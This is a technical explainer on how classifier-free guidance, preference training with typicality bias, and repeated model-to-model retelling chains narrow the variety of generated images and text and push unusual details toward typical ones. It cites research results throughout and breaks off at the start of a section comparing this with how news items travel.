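At the start of sampling, in the stage called direction shift, the noise hides the separate peaks and the network can respond only to their average. Guidance exaggerates the pull toward this average. If working theatres are at +1 and derelict ones at −1, an 80–20 mixture has an average of 0.6. With w = 3, the pull is toward 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is beyond the working theatres at +1.

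As the noise falls, each unfinished picture moves toward one peak or another, a process called mode separation. Jin and colleagues proved that when there are two peaks, pictures in a certain region still reach the rarer one, however strong the guidance. But the early pull has already moved most pictures out of that region, so few become derelict theatres.

In the last stage, concentration, guidance draws pictures closer to the centre of whichever peak they have reached, so two derelict theatres that might have differed in their windows or damage come out more alike.

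Jin and colleagues checked these predictions on text-to-image generators. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, neither of which the prompt mentioned. Weak early guidance gave more varied rooms. To test the last stage, they generated images of a futuristic city, added small random changes partway through, then continued with either strong or weak guidance. Strong guidance made the flying cars nearly identical across images, and the mean squared difference between images was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under weak guidance. Each illustration comes from a single prompt, so they show that the effects can occur but not how large they usually are.

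At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, looked at which features guidance changes. They used a simplified generator whose noise estimates are linear and which knows only the average of each class of images and how the images vary around it. In this generator, guidance divides into three parts:

- a mean shift, which moves every picture in roughly the direction from the average of all images toward the average of the class;
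- a term that strengthens features that vary more within the class than among images in general;
- a term that weakens features that vary more among images in general.

The mean shift doesn't depend on the noise a picture starts from, so it makes pictures more alike. When the researchers applied the parts separately to a real generator, the mean shift alone reproduced most of the effect of guidance at high and moderate noise levels. At low noise levels the linear approximation was no longer accurate, but they argue that guidance still strengthens class-specific details.

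ImageNet's pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show how this could lead to drift. The typical picture shows a person holding the fish, and guidance made this pattern much stronger in generated images. Guidance would therefore make a picture of a tench in a river harder to get unless the prompt asked for it.

Removing guidance wouldn't make the pictures faithful. Li and colleagues found that without it, images of different classes looked too similar, with indistinct subjects that blended into the background. Guidance improves on these generic images by making the subject more recognisable as a member of its class.

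### Stated and unstated details

Guidance may therefore help with a detail that the prompt states while narrowing the range of those it leaves open. If a user asks for a derelict theatre on fire, guidance strengthens whatever distinguishes pictures of derelict theatres from other pictures. This makes the building more likely to look derelict, but also more likely to look like the usual derelict theatre, perhaps with a crumbling ornate entrance rather than a row of shops like the Austral's.

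Stronger guidance improves the match to stated details only up to a point. Jin and colleagues scored how well images matched their prompts using CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. With ten sampling steps, the score was 0.320 at a guidance strength of 3, 0.322 at 5 and 0.313 at 9. A score that predicted how much people would like the images fell from 0.894 at strength 3 to 0.223 at strength 9. Strong guidance did less damage when more steps were used.

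Pfrommer and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about details the prompt leaves unstated. They modelled the pictures that fit a prompt as several peaks at equal distances from a centre. They modelled the pictures the network makes without a prompt as a single bell curve at that centre, with the same spread as each peak. They call the equal spread unrealistic because they expect unprompted pictures to vary much more. In this model, guidance makes the features of each peak more extreme and skews the output toward one "prototypical" picture, the one the sampler would produce from zero noise. The skew has a limit, so some variety remains even when guidance is strong.

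They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image generator, using prompts that produced two versions about equally often without extra guidance. The versions differed in whether the subject faced left or right, or in which of two colours a flower had. They generated 512 images at each guidance strength and had a vision-language model sort them by version. They compared these with a central image made from noise without its coarse structure, because setting the noise to zero often gave defective images. As guidance increased, more of the images showed the same version as the central image, though the other version didn't disappear.

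Guidance can therefore create a default where the model had none. But the central picture is prototypical only for the generator. People don't see a left-facing subject as more typical than a right-facing one, so the test shows a loss of variety rather than drift toward what people consider typical.

Switching off guidance may not be possible in a finished product, because developers routinely train a new network to imitate the guided sampler. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the new network inherits any skew from that sampler.

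### Does the distortion disappear in high dimensions?

Much of the early theory of guidance used toy distributions with only one or two dimensions, whereas a colour image of only 64 × 64 pixels takes 12,288 numbers to describe. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argued that this difference changes the conclusion, because with enough dimensions guidance reproduces the ordinary distribution of pictures given the prompt, p(x | c), rather than the tilted one.

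The argument depends on when the class of an unfinished picture is settled. Before then, guidance pushes the picture toward the class named in the prompt. Afterwards, no other class is plausible, so the estimates with and without the prompt become the same, and multiplying their difference by the guidance weight w has no effect. In high dimensions, the class is settled early enough for ordinary sampling to correct the earlier push.

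In a simulation with two classes, very strong guidance (w = 16) reduced the spread of the output from 1.01 to 0.76 in two dimensions, but only to 0.99 in 200 dimensions. With a finite number of dimensions, d, the average still overshoots, but the overshoot shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The result applies to classes that each form a single cluster, so it doesn't address whether guidance removes a rarer kind of picture within a class. Jin and colleagues studied that question, which is the one that matters for a derelict theatre. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also acknowledge that real generators lose variety. They proposed a version of guidance that weakens as the two estimates converge. On one ImageNet generator, it raised recall from 0.575 to 0.596 and improved the FID from 2.24 to 2.09, so there was some distortion to reduce.

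Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, found that the distortion also depends on the number of classes. If this number grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions, the distortion vanishes, as in the earlier result. If it grows exponentially, some other class remains plausible until late in the process, or even to the end. Guidance then keeps acting, and too little time remains to correct its effects. Ventura and colleagues suggest that text-to-image generation may approach this second case. Captions combine details, and twenty independent yes-or-no details allow more than a million descriptions.

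They also examined prompts that vary continuously instead of naming separate classes. When the prompt and the image features follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, guidance above 1 distorts the output in any number of dimensions. Let ρ be the share of a feature's variance that remains once the prompt is known. In the notation used here, guidance multiplies that remaining variance by

(1 − ρ^(2w−1)) / [(2w − 1)(1 − ρ)]

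If the prompt halves a feature's variance, ρ = 0.5, and guidance with w = 3 cuts the remaining variance to 39%. It also puts the feature's average 1.75 times as far from the overall average as it should be. If the prompt carries no information about the feature, ρ = 1 and the variance doesn't change. On this account, guidance would reduce variation in how the building looks, which the word "theatre" partly determines, but not in the time of day if fires in theatres start at night as often as other events do.

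Pfrommer and colleagues' test doesn't fully fit this explanation, because guidance narrowed the range of directions that subjects faced, which probably has little to do with the caption. Ventura and colleagues assume that the network's estimates are exact both with and without a prompt, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues assume that its estimates without a prompt are crude, citing the poor quality of unprompted images as evidence. If Pfrommer and colleagues are right, better unprompted estimates might reduce the narrowing of unrelated details. Details that the prompt partly determines could still narrow, because the distortion Ventura and colleagues describe occurs even with perfect estimates.

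Measurements on real generators support the view that distortion persists. Ventura and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 20 images for each of 50 prompts at several guidance strengths. As guidance increased, the average image features moved further from their unguided values, and the images varied in fewer ways. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (Peng and Ma, 2026) also reports distortion and reduced variety under strong guidance in flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

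Jin and colleagues and Ventura and colleagues propose changing the guidance strength during sampling. Jin and colleagues start with weak guidance, strengthen it towards the middle and then weaken it again. With ten steps and a strength of 9, this raised the preference score from 0.223 to 0.932. Ventura and colleagues start with strong guidance and finish with negative guidance, which restores variety in their equations, but they haven't yet tested it on a trained network. Neither schedule supplies missing facts, so more variety would make derelict theatres appear more often when the prompt doesn't ask for them, including in pictures of fires at theatres that were in perfect condition.

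## How training on human preferences rewards the familiar

Preference training changes a model's probabilities, whereas temperature and guidance change how a program draws from them. Developers adjust a trained model toward outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate more highly. If the raters prefer familiar text, the model learns to produce more of it, and the usual version of an event may displace the others even at a temperature of 1.

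### From ratings to a new model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on good example answers. The resulting model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y), that predicts these choices:

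P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1.39 points wins 80% of the time.

Finally, developers train the language model to earn high scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes that the language model could exploit, they add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises

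E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over the answers that π produces. KL is the reverse KL divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[r(x, y) / β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best solution because, for each prompt, the quantity that training maximises equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π and π* are the same. Each answer therefore keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. The smaller β is, the more a given difference in score matters.

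### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. They call this typicality bias. They draw on older findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They write the reward as

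r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term, r_true, is the answer's true quality. The second measures the answer's familiarity by its log probability under the base model, because that model has learned what text usually looks like. The weight α sets the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. In this derivation, the base model is also the reference model.

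Putting this reward into the best solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp[r_true(x, y) / β] · exp[(α / β) · log π_ref(y | x)]

The noise has disappeared because it multiplies every answer to a prompt by the same amount. The last factor is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the expression simplifies to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp[r_true(x, y) / β], with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among answers of equal true quality, only the first factor varies, so the effect is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. An 80–20 split between working and derelict theatres then becomes 94–6.

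To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in log probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

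In tests of four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These tests didn't adjust for correctness, however, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the datasets.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research that found very improbable generated text was often defective. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have partly measured a reasonable preference for better writing.

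The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which turns an 80–20 split into 81–19. Using 0.57 directly would give a γ of 6.7 and nearly eliminate the rarer version. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't establish that the bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

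### When variety disappears

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages of training Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They asked a saved version from each stage for poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, from 0% for identical to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but 71% of the total loss happened earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

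Other evidence conflicts on how each training stage affects variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data, and that some models produce outputs that are too varied before fine-tuning.

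If preference training only hides the variety that the base model had, a different prompt might bring it back. Verbalized Sampling applies this idea by asking for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A collapsed model asked for one joke returns its most likely joke. If asked for five with probabilities, it returns its most likely list, which can contain different jokes. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fully collapsed model, a plain list can at best make the listed answers equally likely, while a list with probabilities can approximate the base model's distribution.

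An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* gives the average variety scores behind the reported gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times in creative writing:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling | Gain over one answer per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.9 times |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 1.6 times |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 2.1 times |

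People who compared pairs of outputs also found those from Verbalized Sampling the most varied. But asking for a plain list produced most of the gain on every task, and nearly 90% of it for jokes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all possible answers. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. On open-ended questions, with 50 answers to each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked for all answers and 8.7% with Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.0% and 9.2%. When the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues had put them, the two methods scored almost the same. Verbalized Sampling did better in some tests on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, but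 Liu and colleagues concluded that overall it was similar to the plain request or worse.

The stated probabilities therefore seem to matter less than asking for many answers at once. A model with its earlier jokes in context can avoid repeating them, whatever made it repetitive, so the success of Verbalized Sampling is weak evidence for or against typicality bias as the cause. However, Liu and colleagues found that average quality was lower when models listed all their answers than when they gave one at a time, and that quality declined as the list went on.

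### Other explanations for the collapse

Xiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF can suppress minority preferences even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. The optimal model favors the majority's answer by odds of (51/49)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the majority's answer appears 60% of the time, and with β at 0.01, 98%. With no penalty, it always appears.

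The penalty adds a further distortion by pulling the model toward the reference model, which may favour one answer for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more answers. In experiments with two small language models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

Preference collapse amplifies the majority's preference, whether or not that preference is for the familiar. If 51% of raters preferred unusual stories, it would make the stories more unusual. Typicality bias tilts raters toward familiar stories, and preference collapse can then amplify that tilt.

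*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) goes further, claiming that the objective of reinforcement learning inherently collapses image generators to a single output. Under the formula for π*, the best solution keeps every output that the reference model could produce as long as β is above zero and the scores are finite, although some outputs may become too rare to matter. The solution approaches complete collapse as β approaches zero if a single output has the highest score. Training may stop before it reaches the best solution, or settle on a narrower one.

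*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the probabilities of individual tokens in 14 language models. The researchers found that a few valid continuations received most of the probability, while many others ranked far lower, mixed in with invalid ones. Raising the temperature therefore makes invalid continuations more likely along with the neglected valid ones. This explains why changing the sampling settings can't easily restore variety, but not why training produced these probabilities, so the finding is compatible with typicality bias.

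A simpler possibility is that a model repeats its training examples. AI-written stories often feature a lighthouse and a character called Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a study that traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Favourites that are not typical

Typicality bias predicts that a model will settle on outputs that were already likely under the base model. Some well-known repeated outputs fit this prediction poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", all three of the printed examples began with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that models use names like Elara far more often than human writers do. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, in Chile, when asked for a random city.

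Few people would call Elara a typical name or Valparaíso a typical city. If preference training only sharpened the frequencies in human writing, models should have produced more common names and cities instead. Elara might be more probable in a certain kind of story, but the examples still show that a model can collapse onto something that isn't a prototype.

### True and typical accounts of an event

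The theory predicts a shift toward typical answers when the possible answers are equal in true quality (r_true). Many jokes about coffee are about equally good, but a true account of a fire should earn a higher r_true than a false one. If the difference is large enough, it will outweigh the preference for the familiar.

Raters can notice that a summary has changed "abandoned" to "historic" only if they read the source article. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common problems in collecting ratings, because hurried raters may rely on superficial features. They could then rate a false account that reads well as highly as the true one, or higher.

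A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking matters. Suppose the reference model describes the abandoned theatre accurately 20% of the time and as a working theatre otherwise. Raters who check the article always choose the accurate account, and the others would choose at random if both accounts were equally familiar. With β at 0.5, preference training leads to these results:

| Raters who check | Accurate accounts with no typicality bias (α = 0) | Accurate accounts with typicality bias (α = 0.5) |
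|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 36% | 12% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

Preference training makes the model more accurate when raters have no bias toward the familiar, even if only a small share of them check the facts. If raters do have this bias, training makes the accurate account rarer unless at least a third of them check. The bias has little effect if nearly all of them do.

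Checking can't help when the prompt leaves the detail out. A rater who sees only the words "theatre fire" has no reason to mark down a picture of a working theatre, so the two versions really do tie. Zhang and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for such details. Even then, applying it to real events is an inference, because they studied helpfulness ratings and tasks such as creative writing, not news accounts.

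The reward model can also add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models of human preferences on stylistic features and found that the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. Some developers use a language model as the judge instead, and such a judge does not necessarily favour text like its own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training after the base stage made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it judged other text.

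### Images that are typical but wrong

More direct evidence comes from image scoring. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of images of animals, objects and people. In each pair, the more typical image doesn't match the prompt. One prompt specifies an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat, a more typical animal, but not the branch as specified. The correct and wrong images scored almost the same on two measures of image quality.

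For 900 of the pairs, six people saw the prompt and both images and chose the image that matched the prompt better. The table shows how often the majority chose the correct image, and how often that image scored higher on several automatic measures.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore (trained on human preferences) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
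| HPSv2 (trained on human preferences) | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore (not trained on preference ratings) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A score that couldn't count branches and had no other bias would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, which suggests that they were biased toward the typical subject. ImageReward and GPT-5 were mostly right close to half the time, so their results could come from failing to detect the wrong detail.

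These results don't show that human raters caused the problem. CLIPScore, which doesn't learn from preference ratings, did at least as badly as the preference-trained scores, so ordinary training on captioned images may be enough to produce the bias toward the familiar. The people in the study mostly chose correctly, but they were asked to judge how well the images matched the prompt. Raters who pick the image they like better might behave differently. None of the pairs tested a news event, and the wrong detail was always in the surroundings, not the condition of the main subject.

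Still, developers use such scores to train image generators. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), for example, uses HPSv2 as a training target. A generator trained on this score could receive a higher reward for showing a typical subject than for matching the prompt.

Research on preference-trained generators has mostly measured variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for generators that converge on a narrow range of high-scoring images, and attributes this convergence to biases in the reward model. Its examples are a uniform style and overexposure, though overexposure is not typical of photographs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports that its training method gave 4% to 81% more variety at the same level of alignment. These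 figures compare training methods and don't show how much variety preference training had removed from the original generator.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* checks for diversity collapse by measuring how different the images in a pair look. It checks for semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. The results of Roy and colleagues suggest that this second check could miss a generator replacing unusual subjects with typical ones, because its score could stay the same or even improve.

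## What happens when outputs are fed back in

One model may summarise a news article, another may illustrate the summary, and a third may write a caption for the picture. If each works only from the previous output, a small tendency to replace unusual details with typical ones could build up along the chain.

### Retelling by people

Psychologists studied such chains long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction. One person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Bartlett's most famous material was a Native American ghost story. According to the book's publisher, Cambridge University Press (1995), people changed the story when they retold it because their own background was so different.

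Bartlett found that retold stories lost their individual features and became more conventional. People were little more accurate when the material was familiar. Most of those who passed on a report of a cricket match knew the game well, but they still made almost every possible error.

Bartlett also had people copy a drawing from memory, and the copies seemed to become simpler and more like a typical face. Carbon and Albrecht, in *Bartlett's schema theory* (2012), asked seven students to rate the first six copies from 1 (not like a face) to 7 (very like a face). The average rose from 3.0 to 6.6. But Carbon and Albrecht found no general drift toward faces in their own five experiments, which had 274 participants. In the largest, 177 students copied one another's drawings, and the average rating fell from 4.0 to 3.3.

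The evidence is better for spoken sentences. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) analysed 2,999 recordings from an online game of telephone. The researchers used several language models to estimate how probable each sentence was, then grouped the chains by the probability of their first sentence. Under almost every model, the variance between the groups fell to less than a quarter of its original value, so chains that began with improbable sentences came to resemble the others in probability. However, *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that people preserve how surprising a story is even when they change its facts. An event can therefore lose its details as it is retold without coming to seem ordinary.

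### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out when a chain will settle on what its members already expect. They were interested in how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their model, a learner receives a message x and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each hypothesis h about where it came from:

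P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / P(x)

Here P(h) is the learner's prior, P(x | h) is the probability of the message if h is true, and P(x) is the overall probability of the message. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, with probability P(h | x), and uses it to produce a message for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a particular hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first message was.

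This happens because a further pass leaves the prior unchanged. If hypotheses already occur with their prior probabilities, each message occurs with probability P(x), and the next learner chooses h with probability

Σₓ P(h | x) · P(x) = P(h)

Any distribution other than the prior moves closer to it with each pass, because the prior affects every learner while the first message enters the chain only once.

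The proof assumes that all the learners have the same prior, produce messages in the same way, and know how messages arise, including how often errors occur. Each learner must learn from a single predecessor and sample a hypothesis instead of choosing the most probable one. The chain must also be able to reach every hypothesis from any other.

A version with two hypotheses shows how quickly a detail can disappear. Suppose that 90% of theatre fires are in working theatres and 10% in derelict ones, and that programs miscopy this detail 5% of the time. If a program receives the message "derelict", the probability that the theatre really was derelict is

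(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

The probability isn't higher because working theatres are so common that even a few miscopied reports about them make up a large share of the messages that say "derelict". If the message says "working", the probability that the theatre was derelict is only 0.6%. For a theatre that really was derelict, the chance that the detail survives one pass is therefore 0.95 × 68% + 0.05 × 0.6% ≈ 64%. After n passes, the chance that it is present is

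0.10 + 0.90 × 0.605ⁿ

This gives a derelict share of 30% after three passes and 17% after five, and it settles at 10%. A working theatre, the usual case, becomes derelict in only 4% of passes, far less often than a derelict one becomes working. Yet if 10% of many such chains start with a fire in a derelict theatre, the overall share stays at 10% throughout.

Two changes to the example make a large difference. In the table's third column, 30% of messages leave the detail out, and a program that receives such a message relies only on its prior. In the last column, every message mentions the detail, and programs choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling.

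| Passes | Detail present with sampling | Detail present with sampling and 30% omission | Detail present when programs choose the most probable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 48% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 17% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 11% | 80% |
| Very many | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Choosing the most probable hypothesis keeps the detail because 68% is more than half. If programs miscopied more than 10% of messages, "working" would be the better guess regardless of the message, and the detail would be lost in the first pass. So chains don't always converge to the prior. Real models also have different priors and may misjudge how reliable their sources are.

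### A loop of pictures and captions

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, tested chains of 100 rounds, many more than a news item would normally pass through. In each round, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture in at most 50 words. This description became the next prompt.

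The researchers used a language model to write 100 short scene descriptions and a search program to make them as different in meaning as possible. They ran each description at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3, which gave 700 chains. The temperature applied only to the captions.

One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal, with military action impending. An early picture showed what might have been a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, which then became more elaborate. The chain ended with an empty, luxurious red room.

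To measure such changes, Hintze and colleagues compared the embeddings of the captions, using a distance that is 0 for identical texts and around 1 for unrelated ones. The captions quickly moved away from the starting prompt and levelled off at a distance of about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. But consecutive captions still differed by about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones, and these differences stabilised after about 20 rounds.

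The final captions fell into 12 groups, which included lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial rooms and pastoral villages. The same motifs appeared at every temperature. The number 12 is approximate, because the clustering method divides any collection into groups and the researchers stopped adding groups when more of them improved the fit only a little. Some groups are broad, such as sports and action. The claim in the paper's abstract that diversity "collapses entirely" is too strong for this result, but it is still surprising that such different starting prompts led to so many lighthouses and grand interiors.

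The instructions probably affected the motifs. Hintze and colleagues asked LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged dramatic lighting and splendid buildings. They didn't ask it to preserve facts. They acknowledge that the word limit may have strengthened the convergence. They tried longer descriptions, but their distance measure wasn't comparable between short and long texts.

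The researchers then combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran 40 chains of 100 rounds with each pair. These chains also ended in groups of similar images, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much consecutive captions differed, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. All eight models were open and are now well behind the best available, so newer ones might keep to the subject for longer.

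Hintze and colleagues also ran some chains for 1,000 rounds, but they didn't analyse these systematically. According to the Scimex press release *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the images became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. This is consistent with a chain that settles into a distribution of outputs and can still move between them. In the press release, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to what people photograph, but the experiment didn't vary the training data, so it couldn't test this explanation.

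The final images are generic, but they aren't prototypes of the original subjects. Drift toward the prototype would have turned a prime minister at work into a more typical prime minister, but after 100 rounds the image was an empty red room. Drift toward the prototype could still have occurred in the first few rounds, though the distance measure can't distinguish it from other changes.

Drift may also depend on whether a loop starts from words or from an image. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with the words "a happy day" and went from a wedding photo shoot to a generic walk in a garden. Every picture fitted the original words, because the generator kept adding details that the words left open. Loops that began with an image stayed closer to it. Starting from a photograph of a fire might therefore limit drift more than starting from the phrase "theatre fire".

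*Saying the Unsaid* (2025) uses similar loops, including some with GPT-4o, to study which concepts a system connects. It proposes that both captioning and drawing favour strongly connected concepts over strict visual accuracy, and that repetition makes this preference easier to see.

### A single round

Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, studied a chain much closer in length to the one a news item goes through. They found that rounds after the first changed little, so their main experiments used a single round, in which a model described a photograph and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description. They compared the apparent age, gender and ethnicity of the people in the two pictures.

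The model was told to describe only certain details, such as a person's activity or emotion. Most captions therefore used words like "person" and "they" even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman. The image generator had to fill in the missing details, and it often depicted young women. Among photographs of dance and music, the share showing younger people rose from 33% to 86%, and the share showing women from 23% to 66%.

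Individual details were also poorly preserved. For close-up photographs of happy faces, the researchers compared each original with its replacement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.09 for gender and 0.02 for age. This resembles the two-state example in which every message omits the detail and the prior determines the result after one pass.

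Some of the change may come from the labeling, since Dogan and colleagues used a vision-language model to label the generated pictures, while the original datasets came with human labels. Not every change followed a stereotype. They expected sport to be associated with men, but the share of women in sports pictures rose from about 9% to 20%. The generator's default seems to have mattered more than the usual association of sport with men.

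### Language models that retell text

Text can change in similar ways when language models repeatedly rewrite it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes experiments in which each model received a text, produced a new version and passed it on. The texts tended to move toward particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, depending on the model, the instructions and the original text. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. These are properties of tone and form, so the results don't show whether unusual facts disappeared.

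*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examines information more directly by repeatedly translating a document through several languages and back to the original. It concludes that this repetition distorts information. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research found such distortion even when the prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning. It models repeated paraphrasing and translation as a chain in which each version depends only on the one before, and counts the distinct sentences that appear. A chain may keep producing the same sentence whether or not that sentence is accurate.

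Instructions can also affect how stable a chain looks. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially preserve its meaning. In the paper's test, 15 copies of GPT-3.5 relay a text with that instruction, with no mention of accuracy, or with an instruction to be inaccurate. A newsroom would have good reason to ask for accuracy, however, so the first condition may be the most relevant to news.

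People don't necessarily retell stories more faithfully than models do. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared human retellings with ChatGPT's. According to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. New wording can convey the same facts, and a model that adds little may still leave things out, so novelty is a poor measure of drift.

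A single rewrite is enough to change a text's style. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.4, rewrote 300 personal stories. When the prompt asked only for an improvement, all three models shifted each of the 13 measured features of style in the same direction. For example, they used fewer contractions and first-person words, and more elaborate punctuation. If models also share tendencies in how they treat facts, passing a story through several different models wouldn't cancel out the errors.

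### How a news item compares

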